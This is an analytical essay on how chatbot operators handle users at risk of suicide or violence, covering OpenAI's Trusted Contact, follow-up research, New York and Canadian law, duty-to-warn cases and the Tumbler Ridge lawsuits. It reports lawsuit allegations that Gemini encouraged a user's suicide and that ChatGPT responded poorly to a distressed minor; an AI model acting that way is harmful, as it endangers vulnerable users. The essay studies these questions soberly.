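Counsellors can usually get a caller's cooperation even when the danger is acute. Gould, Lake and colleagues, in *Helping callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, examined 491 reports of calls from people whom counsellors judged to be at imminent risk. On 76.4% of the calls, counsellors got the caller to work with them on staying safe. They sometimes sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation.

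A helpline can find a local counsellor without knowing exactly where the caller is. The US 988 network used to choose a centre by the phone's area code, so someone who had moved from Texas to Maine might reach a counsellor in Texas who knew no clinics in Maine. Federal rules from 2024 require mobile carriers to route calls by the caller's approximate area instead, without passing on the precise location. A chatbot operator could similarly use a person's IP address to choose a helpline, without storing the address with the conversation.

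### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI launched Trusted Contact in ChatGPT on 7 May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and its help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describe the process:

1. An adult with a personal account chooses one other adult and enters that person's email address and, if they like, phone number.
2. ChatGPT sends the person an invitation that explains the role and includes the user's name and email address. They have a week to accept. If they don't, the user can invite someone else.
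3. Automated systems look for conversations that suggest a serious risk of suicide. If they flag one for review, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
4. Trained reviewers assess the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact receives a brief message by email, text, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app. It names the user, says that suicide came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in. It includes nothing from the chat itself.

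The warning in step 3 makes the user's consent more meaningful. OpenAI promises not to send the conversation for human review or notify the contact unless it has warned the user. After a warning, the user can call the contact first and explain. They can also remove the contact at any time, which presumably lets them stop an alert that reviewers haven't yet sent.

But someone who is determined to die also learns from the warning that help may be coming, and has time to act first. Sending an alert without warning would avoid this, though users who heard about such alerts might stop mentioning suicide.

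Human review should reduce false alarms, but it means a stranger may read the conversation. The system can also miss people. *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that only two alerts arrived when Common Sense Media tested the similar system for parents with 450 prompts, though OpenAI disputes the findings. OpenAI's announcement refers to self-harm, while the help page mentions only suicide, so an alert may not go out for someone who cuts themselves without wanting to die.

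Enrolling a contact also weakens the protection a pseudonym gives, because OpenAI then holds the name, email address or phone number of someone who knows the user well. Anyone who obtained that record could ask the contact whose account it was, even if the user had signed up with an invented name and a throwaway email address.

### Who has a trusted contact

OpenAI hasn't published how many people have enrolled. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who claimed "good adoption" but gave no figures. OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, but it hasn't said which figures these will contain, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026).

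Uptake may not be high. NPR's reporter, her editor and several other ChatGPT users had never seen a message about the feature. A colleague who set up a new account wasn't told about it either, and when she asked ChatGPT in voice mode, it suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature doesn't yet work with voice, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it when someone who is typing seems suicidal and very distressed.

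Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to all users before an emergency. In focus groups, people who had been suicidal told the psychologist Ursula Whiteside that they wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

A prompt at sign-up would probably reach many more people, but it wouldn't persuade everyone to name a contact. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, points out that seriously suicidal people often believe they are a burden on others. Such a person is unlikely to volunteer a friend's phone number. Trusted Contact may work best for people who already have someone to confide in, and do little for those who have told only the chatbot.

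Anthropic's published protocol for suicide and self-harm covers detection, the banner and regional helplines, but not an alert to a chosen contact or a later check-in. Google's April announcement doesn't mention either for Gemini. OpenAI offers the alert, but its description of Trusted Contact doesn't include a check-in with the user. A check-in would also suit people who have nobody to enrol.

### Whether follow-up works

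A crisis often returns after a good conversation. In the mid-2000s, 43% of suicidal callers to the US network reported having suicidal thoughts again in the weeks after their call.

*Follow-up with callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues) studied 550 callers whom 41 counsellors at six centres phoned again. Of those interviewed, 79.6% said the follow-up had stopped them from killing themselves, and 90.6% said it had kept them safe. The Suicide Prevention Resource Center's summary, *Crisis Center Follow-Up Calls Reduce Risk of Suicide* (2017), also reports that the callers at highest risk reported the most benefit and that nobody said the calls had made things worse.

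These figures are encouraging but can't be taken literally. Even among helpline callers, far fewer than four in five would otherwise have died, so the answers must partly express gratitude. The study had no comparison group and included only people who had accepted the calls and agreed to be interviewed. Those who received more calls reported more benefit, but this may be because people who found the calls useful kept answering.

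ED-SAFE, a study of 1,376 patients in eight US emergency departments, offers better evidence. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the departments first gave their usual care, then screened all patients for suicide risk, and finally combined screening with an intervention. SPRC's *Preventing Suicide in the Emergency Department* says the intervention included a safety plan, up to seven phone calls to the patient over a year, and up to four calls to a relative or friend the patient had named. Screening alone didn't reduce suicide attempts.

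Brown University (2017), where the lead author worked, reported that patients' risk of attempting suicide was 20% lower with the full intervention than under usual care, and that they made 30% fewer attempts in total. In absolute terms, the share who made an attempt fell from about 23% to 18%. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so other changes between the phases may explain part of the difference. The study also can't separate the effect of the calls from that of the safety plan.

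Letters are cheaper than calls. In a randomised trial published in 2001, Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom sent short, caring letters over five years to former psychiatric patients who had refused further treatment. *One Size Does Not Fit All* reports that fewer of them died by suicide than in a group that got no letters. The difference was statistically significant only in the first two years, and it rested on few deaths because the trial had just 843 patients.

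Later trials of such "caring contacts" have had mixed results. *One Size Does Not Fit All* describes one in which suicidal US military personnel who received supportive text messages made fewer suicide attempts over 12 months. However, the messages made no clear difference to the trial's main measures, which were current suicidal thoughts and incidents such as hospital admissions. *Piloting an ecological momentary assessment block design to examine suicide outcomes* reports that the most consistent benefit across the research is a lower risk of suicide attempts.

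The largest evaluation found no such benefit. *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans* (Reger, Legler and colleagues, 2024) studied 102,709 US veterans who had contacted a crisis line and were then sent nine cards over a year. The researchers randomised only whether a clinician or a fellow veteran signed the cards, and this made no difference. They also compared recipients with veterans who had contacted the line but received no cards, and found that 7.7% of recipients and 7.8% of the others attempted suicide in the following year.

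Reger and colleagues found that recipients were more likely to use mental health care, but only after statistical adjustment. Before adjustment, 70.9% of recipients and 75.1% of the others had an outpatient mental health visit. The adjustment may well be right, because the groups had previously used different amounts of care and the pandemic disrupted appointments, but relying on it makes the finding less certain.

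All these studies relied on a phone number or a postal address, and none tested a chatbot. The ED-SAFE patients gave informed consent, and the US helpline network asks callers for permission before phoning them again. The veterans' programme sent cards to everyone with a usable address unless they opted out, and 70 of about 94,000 did. Most trials of caring contacts have recruited people who were already receiving crisis or mental health care, whereas a chatbot user may never have told another person about their crisis.

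Even with a phone number, follow-up can miss the people who need it most. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* followed 2,000 young callers to a Chinese hotline. Researchers couldn't reach 17.2% of them during the next year, and these callers had reported a strong intention to die more often than the others.

The trials can also be used to estimate roughly what an operator could gain by requiring contact details. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 users in crisis would attempt suicide in the next year, and that follow-up cuts a person's risk by a fifth, as in ED-SAFE. If follow-up is optional and 30% accept, it prevents 12 attempts. If the operator requires a phone number from everyone and 20% leave, follow-up prevents 32 attempts among those who stay. The requirement then prevents more attempts overall than the optional scheme only if it causes fewer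 than 20 extra attempts among the 200 who leave, meaning their risk rises by less than ten percentage points.

Nobody knows how much their risk would rise. If follow-up from a chatbot worked no better than the veterans' cards, requiring a number would drive people away without any benefit. Keeping the number optional is safer until somebody has tested chatbot follow-up, and the operator can try to raise the 30% by asking at a better moment.

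### A check-in without a name

The US network's 2022 guidance is a good starting point for a chatbot. Under its preliminary rules, counsellors ask everyone who has had suicidal thoughts in the past 24 hours whether they would like a follow-up. Those who agree receive at least two calls, the first normally one to three days later. If someone doesn't answer, counsellors try at least three times. The sample consent form covers when to call, whether it is safe to leave a voicemail and what to say if somebody else answers. It also has a space for the person's name, but a nickname would do.

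A chatbot could ask a similar question at the end of a crisis conversation: "Would you like a message on Wednesday to see how you are?" The simplest way to deliver the message is through an inbox in the app. An account holder would see a neutral notification, and a logged-out user could save a private link. The operator would not need a name, phone number or email address, but the message would reach only people who open the app or the link again.

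A text message is harder to miss. The operator could store the phone number separately from the conversation, with only the agreed time, the language and any instructions about privacy. It should first send a code to confirm the number, so that nobody can enrol a stranger. It could delete the number after the second contact or the third failed attempt, usually within about a week. It should tell the user that the phone company may still have a record of the text.

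Users should also choose how often they hear from the service. In *Patient perspectives on an intervention after suicide attempt*, many patients valued regular calls from a nurse, but some found them intrusive when they were too frequent or unscheduled. If a user replies that things are no better, the message should lead them to a person who can help, since people made the calls in the helpline study and ED-SAFE.

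Any scheme that relies on a chosen contact fails for users who haven't named one. A check-in still works for them, which is a good reason for an operator to offer both.

The chosen contact may be part of the danger. Suppose a controlling husband makes his wife name him as her trusted contact. An alert tells him that she has discussed suicide, and he could use that to demand her phone or threaten her in a custody dispute. Leaving out the transcript reduces the harm but doesn't prevent it. She can remove him in the settings, but he may be checking them. An operator could let her pause alerts without any visible change, or let her choose a helpline as her contact instead of a relative.

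A shared phone creates a similar problem, because a partner or parent may read the text first. The text should therefore not mention suicide or the chatbot. The user could choose a harmless phrase that they will recognise, but if it is too bland, they may delete the text as spam. The inbox may be better for someone who can't safely receive a text, as long as nobody else uses the account.

### New York's twelve-hour rule

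From 1 January 2027, a chatbot's check-in could break New York law even if the user asked for it. Under the memory rule in the text published by the New York State Senate, a chatbot can't use, after twelve hours or in a new session, what a minor or an unchecked user told it about their wellbeing. The helpline network's first follow-up call normally comes after at least 24 hours, so a chatbot that followed the same schedule would check in after the twelve-hour limit.

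Suppose a 16-year-old in Buffalo writes at 10 p.m. on Monday that she wants to die, and accepts the offer of a check-in. The table gives a plausible reading of the law, which no court has yet interpreted.

| What happens next | Is it allowed? |
|---|---|
| At 8 a.m. on Tuesday, the chatbot opens a new session and asks whether she still feels that way | No, because she said it in an earlier session |
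| At noon on Tuesday, it asks the same question in the session she left open | No, because 14 hours have passed |
| On Wednesday, it sends a fixed message: "You asked for this reminder. You can call 988 at any time" | Unclear, because the message reveals nothing about her health but exists because of what she said |
| On Wednesday, she writes that she still wants to die | Yes, the chatbot may respond to what she has just said |
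| On Wednesday, a helpline counsellor phones her with her consent | Probably, because the law restricts the chatbot's features and not a counsellor's |

The law separately limits unsolicited questions about emotions, which adds to the uncertainty. The girl asked for the check-in, so the question is arguably solicited, but the chatbot can establish that only by using a personal request she made on Monday.

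Trusted Contact should be less affected, because reviewers aim to act within an hour on something the user has just written. But OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT also looks for warning signs that emerge over time. The law would probably bar it from comparing an unchecked user's despairing messages this week with similar ones from last week.

Legislators had a sensible reason for the rule. A company might also send a message like "You seemed sad yesterday, do you want to talk?" to bring a lonely teenager back to its app. An exception for anything a company calls a check-in would be easy to abuse. A narrower exception could cover only messages the user has requested, limit them to two or three, and require each to offer human help.

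The law doesn't apply while a user is physically outside the state. An operator could therefore check on the girl from Buffalo while she was visiting an aunt in New Jersey, but it would first have to know her location.

The attorney general may write rules to carry out the law but probably cannot add an exception to it. Unless the legislature adds one, the safest option for the operator is to ask the girl whether a helpline may phone her. She would then have to give a phone number, which a message in the app would not have required.

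## Alerting parents or police without consent

When a user refuses all help or wants to hurt someone else, the operator has to decide whether to tell a parent or the police without the user's consent. US and Canadian privacy laws permit this in some emergencies, but Van Dort, in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, finds nothing in either country's law that in early 2026 required an operator to report a credible threat of violence. Companies have therefore made their own rules.

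### Whom OpenAI alerts

In August 2025, OpenAI said that when users seem to be planning to harm other people, its automated systems pass their conversations to a small team of trained reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI may tell the police. The company said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police at the time, out of respect for users' privacy.

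The rules differ for teenagers. Sam Altman wrote in September 2025 that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent. Later that month, OpenAI began sending alerts to parents with a linked account. Reviewers check conversations the system flags. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI sends the parent an email, text or phone notification without a transcript.

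The table sums up the rules as OpenAI announced them.

| User | Danger to themselves | Danger to others |
|---|---|---|
| 16, with a linked parent | Alert to the parent, then possibly to the authorities | Possible report to police |
| 16, with no linked parent | Crisis resources, and possibly an alert to the authorities | Possible report to police |
| 40 | Crisis resources, plus an alert to a Trusted Contact if they chose one | Possible report to police |

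A teenager agrees to link the accounts but doesn't approve each alert. They can end the link, though OpenAI then tells the parent.

There is a good reason to treat a user's danger to themselves differently from a danger to others. An adult who confides a wish to die has some claim to decide who else finds out, and may never mention it again if the police turn up. A person whom a user plans to attack has had no say in whether to accept the risk. But the adult's claim is weaker in an acute crisis, when they may not be deciding freely and the crisis may pass within hours.

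### Tumbler Ridge, from the ban to the lawsuits

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in the small town of Tumbler Ridge in northern British Columbia. According to a letter from OpenAI's vice-president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026), human reviewers then considered whether the account broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because it had not identified credible and imminent planning.

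Van Rootselaar then used a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it missed her. The company says it discovered the account only after the shooting, once her name was public.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. The B.C. government (2026) reports that 27 others were wounded.

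O'Leary wrote her letter 16 days later. By then OpenAI had loosened its criteria so that reviewers could refer a user even if they had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would report the June account to police. She also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users. In April, Altman apologised publicly, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to Daily Hive's *B.C. wants to sue OpenAI in aftermath of Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

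Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman that month, and 30 people who had been at the school sued on 2 September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province filed its own suit in California on 21 September. Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, quotes the suit's central claim that one telephone call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) could have prevented the tragedy.

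The facts so far are not in serious dispute, except for the province's claim about the telephone call and Eby's complaint, but what happened inside OpenAI is. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that the company's investigators judged the June conversations a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP. The September suits also allege that the company's public relations side, under global affairs chief Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* describes a similar allegation in the province's suit, that company leaders rejected a staff recommendation.

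Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had taken part in the decision, and denied that public relations had any influence on it. His statement doesn't rule out disagreement among the reviewers, but O'Leary's letter doesn't mention any.

The claim about the single call is also hard to prove. The RCMP says officers had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there that were later returned. A report from OpenAI might have given police the information they needed to act, or they might have filed it without acting. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) shows why the company wants this argument heard in British Columbia, where the police officers, school officials and mental health workers are.

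An identity check would probably not have changed OpenAI's decision in June not to call the police. The company had people reading the conversations, and its stated reason was the lack of imminent planning, not uncertainty about who the user was. A check might have stopped the second account. That would have helped by keeping the user off the chatbot, but the danger would have remained, because a banned user whom nobody reports still has the same intentions.

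On 18 November, OpenAI asked the federal court in California to dismiss all 41 suits. It argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots and that it had no duty to warn anyone (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The families want to stay in California partly because some of them could recover little more than funeral costs under British Columbia's wrongful death rules.

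The court has not yet ruled on that motion, but on 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered most of the chat logs released, effective 8 December. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she found OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. She also called ChatGPT's responses to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues" a central issue in the cases. The chatbot's replies in the logs may therefore matter as much as what OpenAI failed to report.

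### A therapist's duty to warn

The plaintiffs' main legal model comes from psychotherapy. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The hospital's clinicians asked the campus police to detain him, but officers found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her.

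In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim once they determine, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. They can do this by, for example, warning the victim, telling the police or having the patient admitted to hospital. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 US states that now impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 that only permit therapists to act, and four with neither rule.

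In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), Canada's Supreme Court allowed a psychiatrist to reveal a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable group of people, but did not rule that he had to.

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the Tumbler Ridge school, argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law. This is true, but it does not by itself rule out a duty. California's statute mainly protects therapists. It limits their liability to cases where a patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, and a company without a licence also lacks that protection. The court created the original duty before the statute existed, and based it on the therapist's special relationship with the patient.

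A California court would first consider whether a company has a special relationship with a user whom no employee has met, or owes a duty for some other reason. It would then weigh policy reasons for limiting that duty, such as how foreseeable the harm was and how heavy a burden the duty would be. Stacey has a decent argument on foreseeability, since people at OpenAI had read the conversations. Lior considers the case relatively straightforward for the same reason.

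She also argues for a duty on the grounds that an AI company would betray its users less by warning a victim than a therapist would, because its promise of confidentiality is much weaker than a therapist's professional one. But many users don't know how weak the company's promise is, and a legal duty to report would weaken it further.

A therapist can usually question the patient, consult colleagues and arrange hospital treatment. *Management of Threats of Violence Under California's Duty-to-Protect Statute* examined 229 warnings about threatened violence from 1987 to 1989 and found that half came from psychiatric hospitals and 22% from crisis clinics. The people who gave them had presumably met the patient in most cases. An OpenAI reviewer has only text, which might describe a real plan, belong to a novel or be a joke. Lior points out that even trained therapists struggle to predict violence.

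A chatbot user may also make a threat without identifying a victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a boy had said he would kill an unnamed child in the neighbourhood, and he killed one soon after his release from custody. The California Supreme Court rejected the claim, holding that the county had no duty to warn because no victim was identifiable. The Tumbler Ridge families would have to persuade a court either that the people at a particular school, or in a town of a few thousand, are identifiable enough, or that telling the police would have been an adequate precaution even without a named victim.

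In LMU Newsroom's *Why the families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims may face difficult issues*, the law professor Colin Doyle says another obstacle is that American law generally disfavours holding a company responsible for other people's independent acts. The plaintiffs have a way around this, because they also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the attack. If ChatGPT itself made the shooting more likely, a court would not need to compare it to a therapist.

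A duty that makes operators liable only for threats they know about could lead them to stop checking, though Lior expects courts to reject such wilful blindness. Extending the duty to threats they should have known about would push them to read far more private conversations.

Therapists' experience suggests that a duty to report may also discourage dangerous people from talking. In *Doing Their Duty*, Edwards (2014) compared homicide rates across US states as they adopted different duty-to-warn laws at different times. He found that mandatory laws raised homicides by about 5%, and suggested that some patients avoided treatment that would have prevented violence. The mechanism is plausible, but the size of the effect is hard to believe, because it would mean that roughly one homicide in 21 in states with those laws happened because the law had discouraged somebody from seeing a therapist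 or speaking openly to one. Other changes in those states may explain part of the rise, but the study is still a reason not to assume that a duty to report can only save lives.

### Suicide and the duty to tell parents

American courts have been less willing to require warnings about suicide, except where children are concerned. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court refused to extend *Tarasoff* to a psychiatrist who had not told a patient's parents that she was suicidal. But in *Eisel v. Board of Education* (1991), Maryland's highest court held that two school counsellors had a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent a 13-year-old girl's suicide, which could include telling her father. The counsellors had heard that she had told friends she wanted to die, but they questioned her and accepted her denial without telling him.

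The suicide lawsuits against chatbot companies mostly rely on product liability and negligence. The best known is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Matthew and Maria Raine filed in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam died. They allege that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody intervened. They asked the court to order age verification and parental controls, among other changes. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use.

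Google faces a similar claim. Jonathan Gavalas's father alleges that Gemini encouraged his son's suicide. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks, but no one restricted it. Lior thinks such cases may call for an emergency contact even for adults.

By September 2026, NPR had counted more than 30 suits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harm to chatbot users, not including the 30 new Tumbler Ridge complaints. Bond's report on that count mentions no verdicts. One of the suits is by the state of Florida, which accuses OpenAI of failing to warn users that ChatGPT could be dangerous. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* describes a Canadian mother's claim over her daughter's death. An operator can't know whether failing to alert a parent makes it liable until an appeals court decides one of these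 cases.

The allegations about flags present operators with an awkward choice, because a company that detects a crisis 377 times and only repeats a helpline number looks worse in court than one that never detected it. This is perverse, because the first company has at least built the means to help.

### What Canada and California ask of operators

In *The urgent need for AI mental health regulation after Tumbler Ridge* (KevinMD, 2026), Sophie Nunnelley, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argues that people asking why OpenAI didn't report the account are questioning the wrong party. She says that a company can't be blamed for acting like a company when there is no law, and that a duty to report is only a small part of what governments need to decide. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that companies should have to report violent threats because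 the only people now checking the safety systems are those who profit from them.

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026, four months after the shooting. The first-reading text, Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), doesn't require chatbot operators to notify the police. Section 51 applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, or to kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is open then and lets them interact with a human. Section 52 lets the government add further measures by regulation, which could conceivably include a duty to notify.

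Section 58 requires each operator to tell a new Digital Safety Commission what criteria it uses, "if any", to decide when to notify police about a risk of death or serious injury to another person. The operator must also report how many notifications it made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. It publishes this information, except for the circumstances, any personal information and anything that could harm an investigation.

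This is a sensible first step, because legislators can't set a good threshold without knowing how often operators report people and how often they are right. The section doesn't cover how often they are right, though, and the Commission should ask. It would also help to know how many cases reviewers considered and rejected, because Tumbler Ridge would have appeared only in that number.

The crisis rule requires only a rough location to find a local service, not a name or account. But operators could do harm if they take "immediately interrupt" literally. A chatbot that breaks off mid-conversation could discourage a lonely teenager as much as the flat refusals that worried the practitioners in Cha and colleagues' study. An operator could reduce this risk by having the chatbot offer the service and then stay with the user until somebody answers.

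California's Adam's Law lets operators choose between telling a linked parent and offering a crisis line when a child is in crisis. This protects a teenager whose parent is the problem, as long as the operator considers which option suits the child. But an operator might always choose the crisis line, because showing a number costs almost nothing, while an alert requires reviewers who work at night. The parents who campaigned for the law may then not get the alerts they wanted.

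In the EU, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is unclear whether a chatbot that stores conversations counts as a hosting service. The duty applies to suspected crimes, so it generally wouldn't cover a user who is a danger only to themselves.

Van Dort proposes a compromise based on the US system for reporting child sexual abuse material. There, operators must send such material to a national centre as soon as they know about it, but don't have to search for it. A similar centre could receive threats of violence, and experts there would decide which ones to pass to the police. This would take the decision away from a company worried about its image, but it would also give a second organisation a large collection of very private conversations.

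### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and 100 of them are planning an attack. An automated detector catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users. Human reviewers then keep 90% of the true cases and clear 99% of the false ones. These assumptions are fairly generous.

| Stage | Planning an attack | Not planning an attack |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 |
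| Flagged by the detector | 90 | About 10,000 |
| Reported to police | 81 | About 100 |

The detector wrongly flags only one harmless user in 10,000, yet fewer than 1% of the users it flags are dangerous. Among those the reviewers don't clear, 45% are dangerous. The system still misses 19 planners, ten because the detector didn't flag them and nine because reviewers cleared them. On OpenAI's account, Van Rootselaar would belong with those nine, because human review found no credible and imminent planning. The plaintiffs allege that reviewers recognised the threat and company leaders overruled them, a kind of failure the example doesn't include.

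The result depends heavily on how rare attackers are. If only ten of the 100 million users were planning an attack, the same system would report about eight of them along with 100 innocent people, so more than 92% of the reports would be wrong. The reviewers may also do worse than the example assumes, because the harmless conversations that a detector wrongly flags, such as a crime writer's notes, are the ones most likely to mislead a person too. If operators sent everything they flagged to a centre like Van Dort's, its experts would have to search 10,000 conversations to find 90 planners.

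OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo. With about 1.2 billion users, that is roughly one referral for every six million people, compared with one for every 550,000 in the example. So OpenAI either is far more selective than the example or sees fewer threats. The number of referrals doesn't show how many of the people referred were dangerous.

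Loosening the criteria, as OpenAI has done, catches more planners, but the number of false reports per additional planner rises. Suppose reviewers now keep 95% of the true cases but clear only 95% of the false ones. They report between 85 and 86 planners and 500 innocent people, or about 89 more false reports for each additional planner than under the stricter criteria.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how many lives reporting saves. Suppose one planner in 20 would have attacked, and reporting stops half of those attacks. The original 81 reports then prevent about two attacks. If each would have killed eight people, as in Tumbler Ridge, the reports save about 16 lives and lead to 100 mistaken police visits, a trade-off most people would accept. The looser criteria save about 0.9 more lives but lead to 400 more mistaken visits. Those extra visits would cause as many deaths as the looser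 criteria prevent only if about one in 440 ended in a death. If a typical attack would have killed one person instead of eight, that break-even rate would be about one in 3,600.

Police visits are surely not very deadly, so counting deaths supports reporting more than privacy advocates tend to admit. But that count omits nonfatal harms and the people who stop confiding in a chatbot once they know it may call the police.

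Suicidal users present a different problem because there are so many of them. If OpenAI reported one in 100 of the roughly 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning each week, the police would have to make 12,000 visits a week, or more than 600,000 a year. No police force has the staff or training for that, even if every report were correct, which is another reason to treat self-harm differently from threats.

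### Harm from police visits and alerts to parents

A police visit can do serious harm when the person is frightened, confused or armed. The Washington Post found 178 cases between 2019 and 2021 in which US officers shot and killed people they had been called to help. In June 2020, an officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, shot and killed Chantel Moore, 26, during a wellness check. He said she had come towards him with a knife.

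These cases show that the risk is real, but its size is unknown because nobody keeps a reliable count of the welfare checks that end peacefully, and there must be a great many. Looking only at deaths also misses more common harms, such as being handcuffed, held overnight in a psychiatric ward against one's will or watched by neighbours. Where a city can send a mental health team without police, an operator that knows the user's location should ask for one first, at least if the user threatens nobody else.

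The closest evidence on alerts about teenagers comes from software that American schools use to scan pupils' messages and documents. The Associated Press reported in August 2025 that one such program, Gaggle, flagged more than 1,200 incidents in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them non-issues. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 cases of involuntary hospitalisation. Some of those children may well have needed it, but if about one alert in seven leads to forced hospitalisation, there needs to be very good evidence that the system helps.

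RAND researchers who studied school software that alerts staff to pupils at risk of suicide found little evidence in 2023 of either benefit or harm. School staff describe cases in which an alert let them reach a suicidal pupil in time, and it would be unreasonable to dismiss all of these accounts. But nobody has compared what happened to these pupils with what happened to similar pupils without the software.

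Telling a parent can also reveal things the teenager has good reason to hide. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, 29% of LGBTQ+ students said that school monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. Because the question included acquaintances, many students may have been describing the same few incidents. But family reactions matter a great deal. Caitlin Ryan and colleagues reported in 2009 that lesbian, gay and bisexual young adults whose families had strongly rejected them were about eight times as likely to have attempted suicide as those who had faced little or no family rejection. The study found a correlation in a sample of 224 people and didn't test alerts.

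A worried parent who learns that their teenager is in acute distress will ask why, and may demand to see the phone, even if the alert includes no transcript. Reviewers already read the conversation, so before sending an alert they could check for signs of abuse or fear of a parent without needing more information about the user. If they found any, they could offer the teenager a human counsellor instead.

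For most families, though, an alert is probably good. A parent can sit with the child, lock away medicines and firearms, and make an appointment in the morning, none of which a chatbot can do. Some young people in RAND's survey had confided only in a chatbot. Many of their parents would presumably have wanted to help but didn't know anything was wrong.

The alert also has to reach the parent, and Common Sense Media and OpenAI disagree about how reliably it does. A parent who takes the lack of an alert as a sign that their child is safe may watch less closely than one who never linked the accounts.

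### The cost of a missed warning

The best reply to these concerns is that a mistaken visit usually ends with an apology, while a missed attack can kill many people in minutes. The US Secret Service studied 67 plots against schools that were stopped between 2006 and 2018. Most were discovered because the planner had told somebody, often a classmate, who then reported it. If some planners now tell a chatbot instead, the company that runs it may be the only one able to report the plot.

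This strongly supports reporting specific, credible threats against other people, and OpenAI now accepts that the June 2025 account should have qualified for reporting. It gives less support to a low threshold, because a warning only helps if someone acts on it, and every false report makes a true one a little easier to overlook. In January 2018, a caller told the FBI that Nikolas Cruz might shoot people at a school. The FBI never passed the tip to its Miami office, and Cruz killed 17 people in Parkland, Florida, the following month.

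The campus police in the Tarasoff case had also received a warning. They talked to Poddar, believed him and let him go.

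## Keeping conversations and identity records from leaking or being seized

To alert a parent or the police, an operator needs records of what its users said and information that identifies them. It can promise to keep those records confidential, but a thief can steal them, a court can order the operator to hand them over, and the operator can later use them for something else. Anonymity is stronger because it doesn't depend on the operator keeping its promise. If the operator never learned a user's name, neither a thief nor a court can get it from the operator's files.

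The promise may also be weaker than users think. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked a judge in August 2026 to dismiss a privacy suit because the plaintiff had accepted terms saying that the company may disclose users' prompts to third parties.

### Leaked identity documents

In September 2025, attackers obtained the ID images of about 70,000 users of Discord, a chat platform. Discord said the attackers had breached 5CA, a customer service contractor, and not Discord itself (Fortune, 2026). 5CA denies that anyone hacked its systems, according to the security company Bitdefender.

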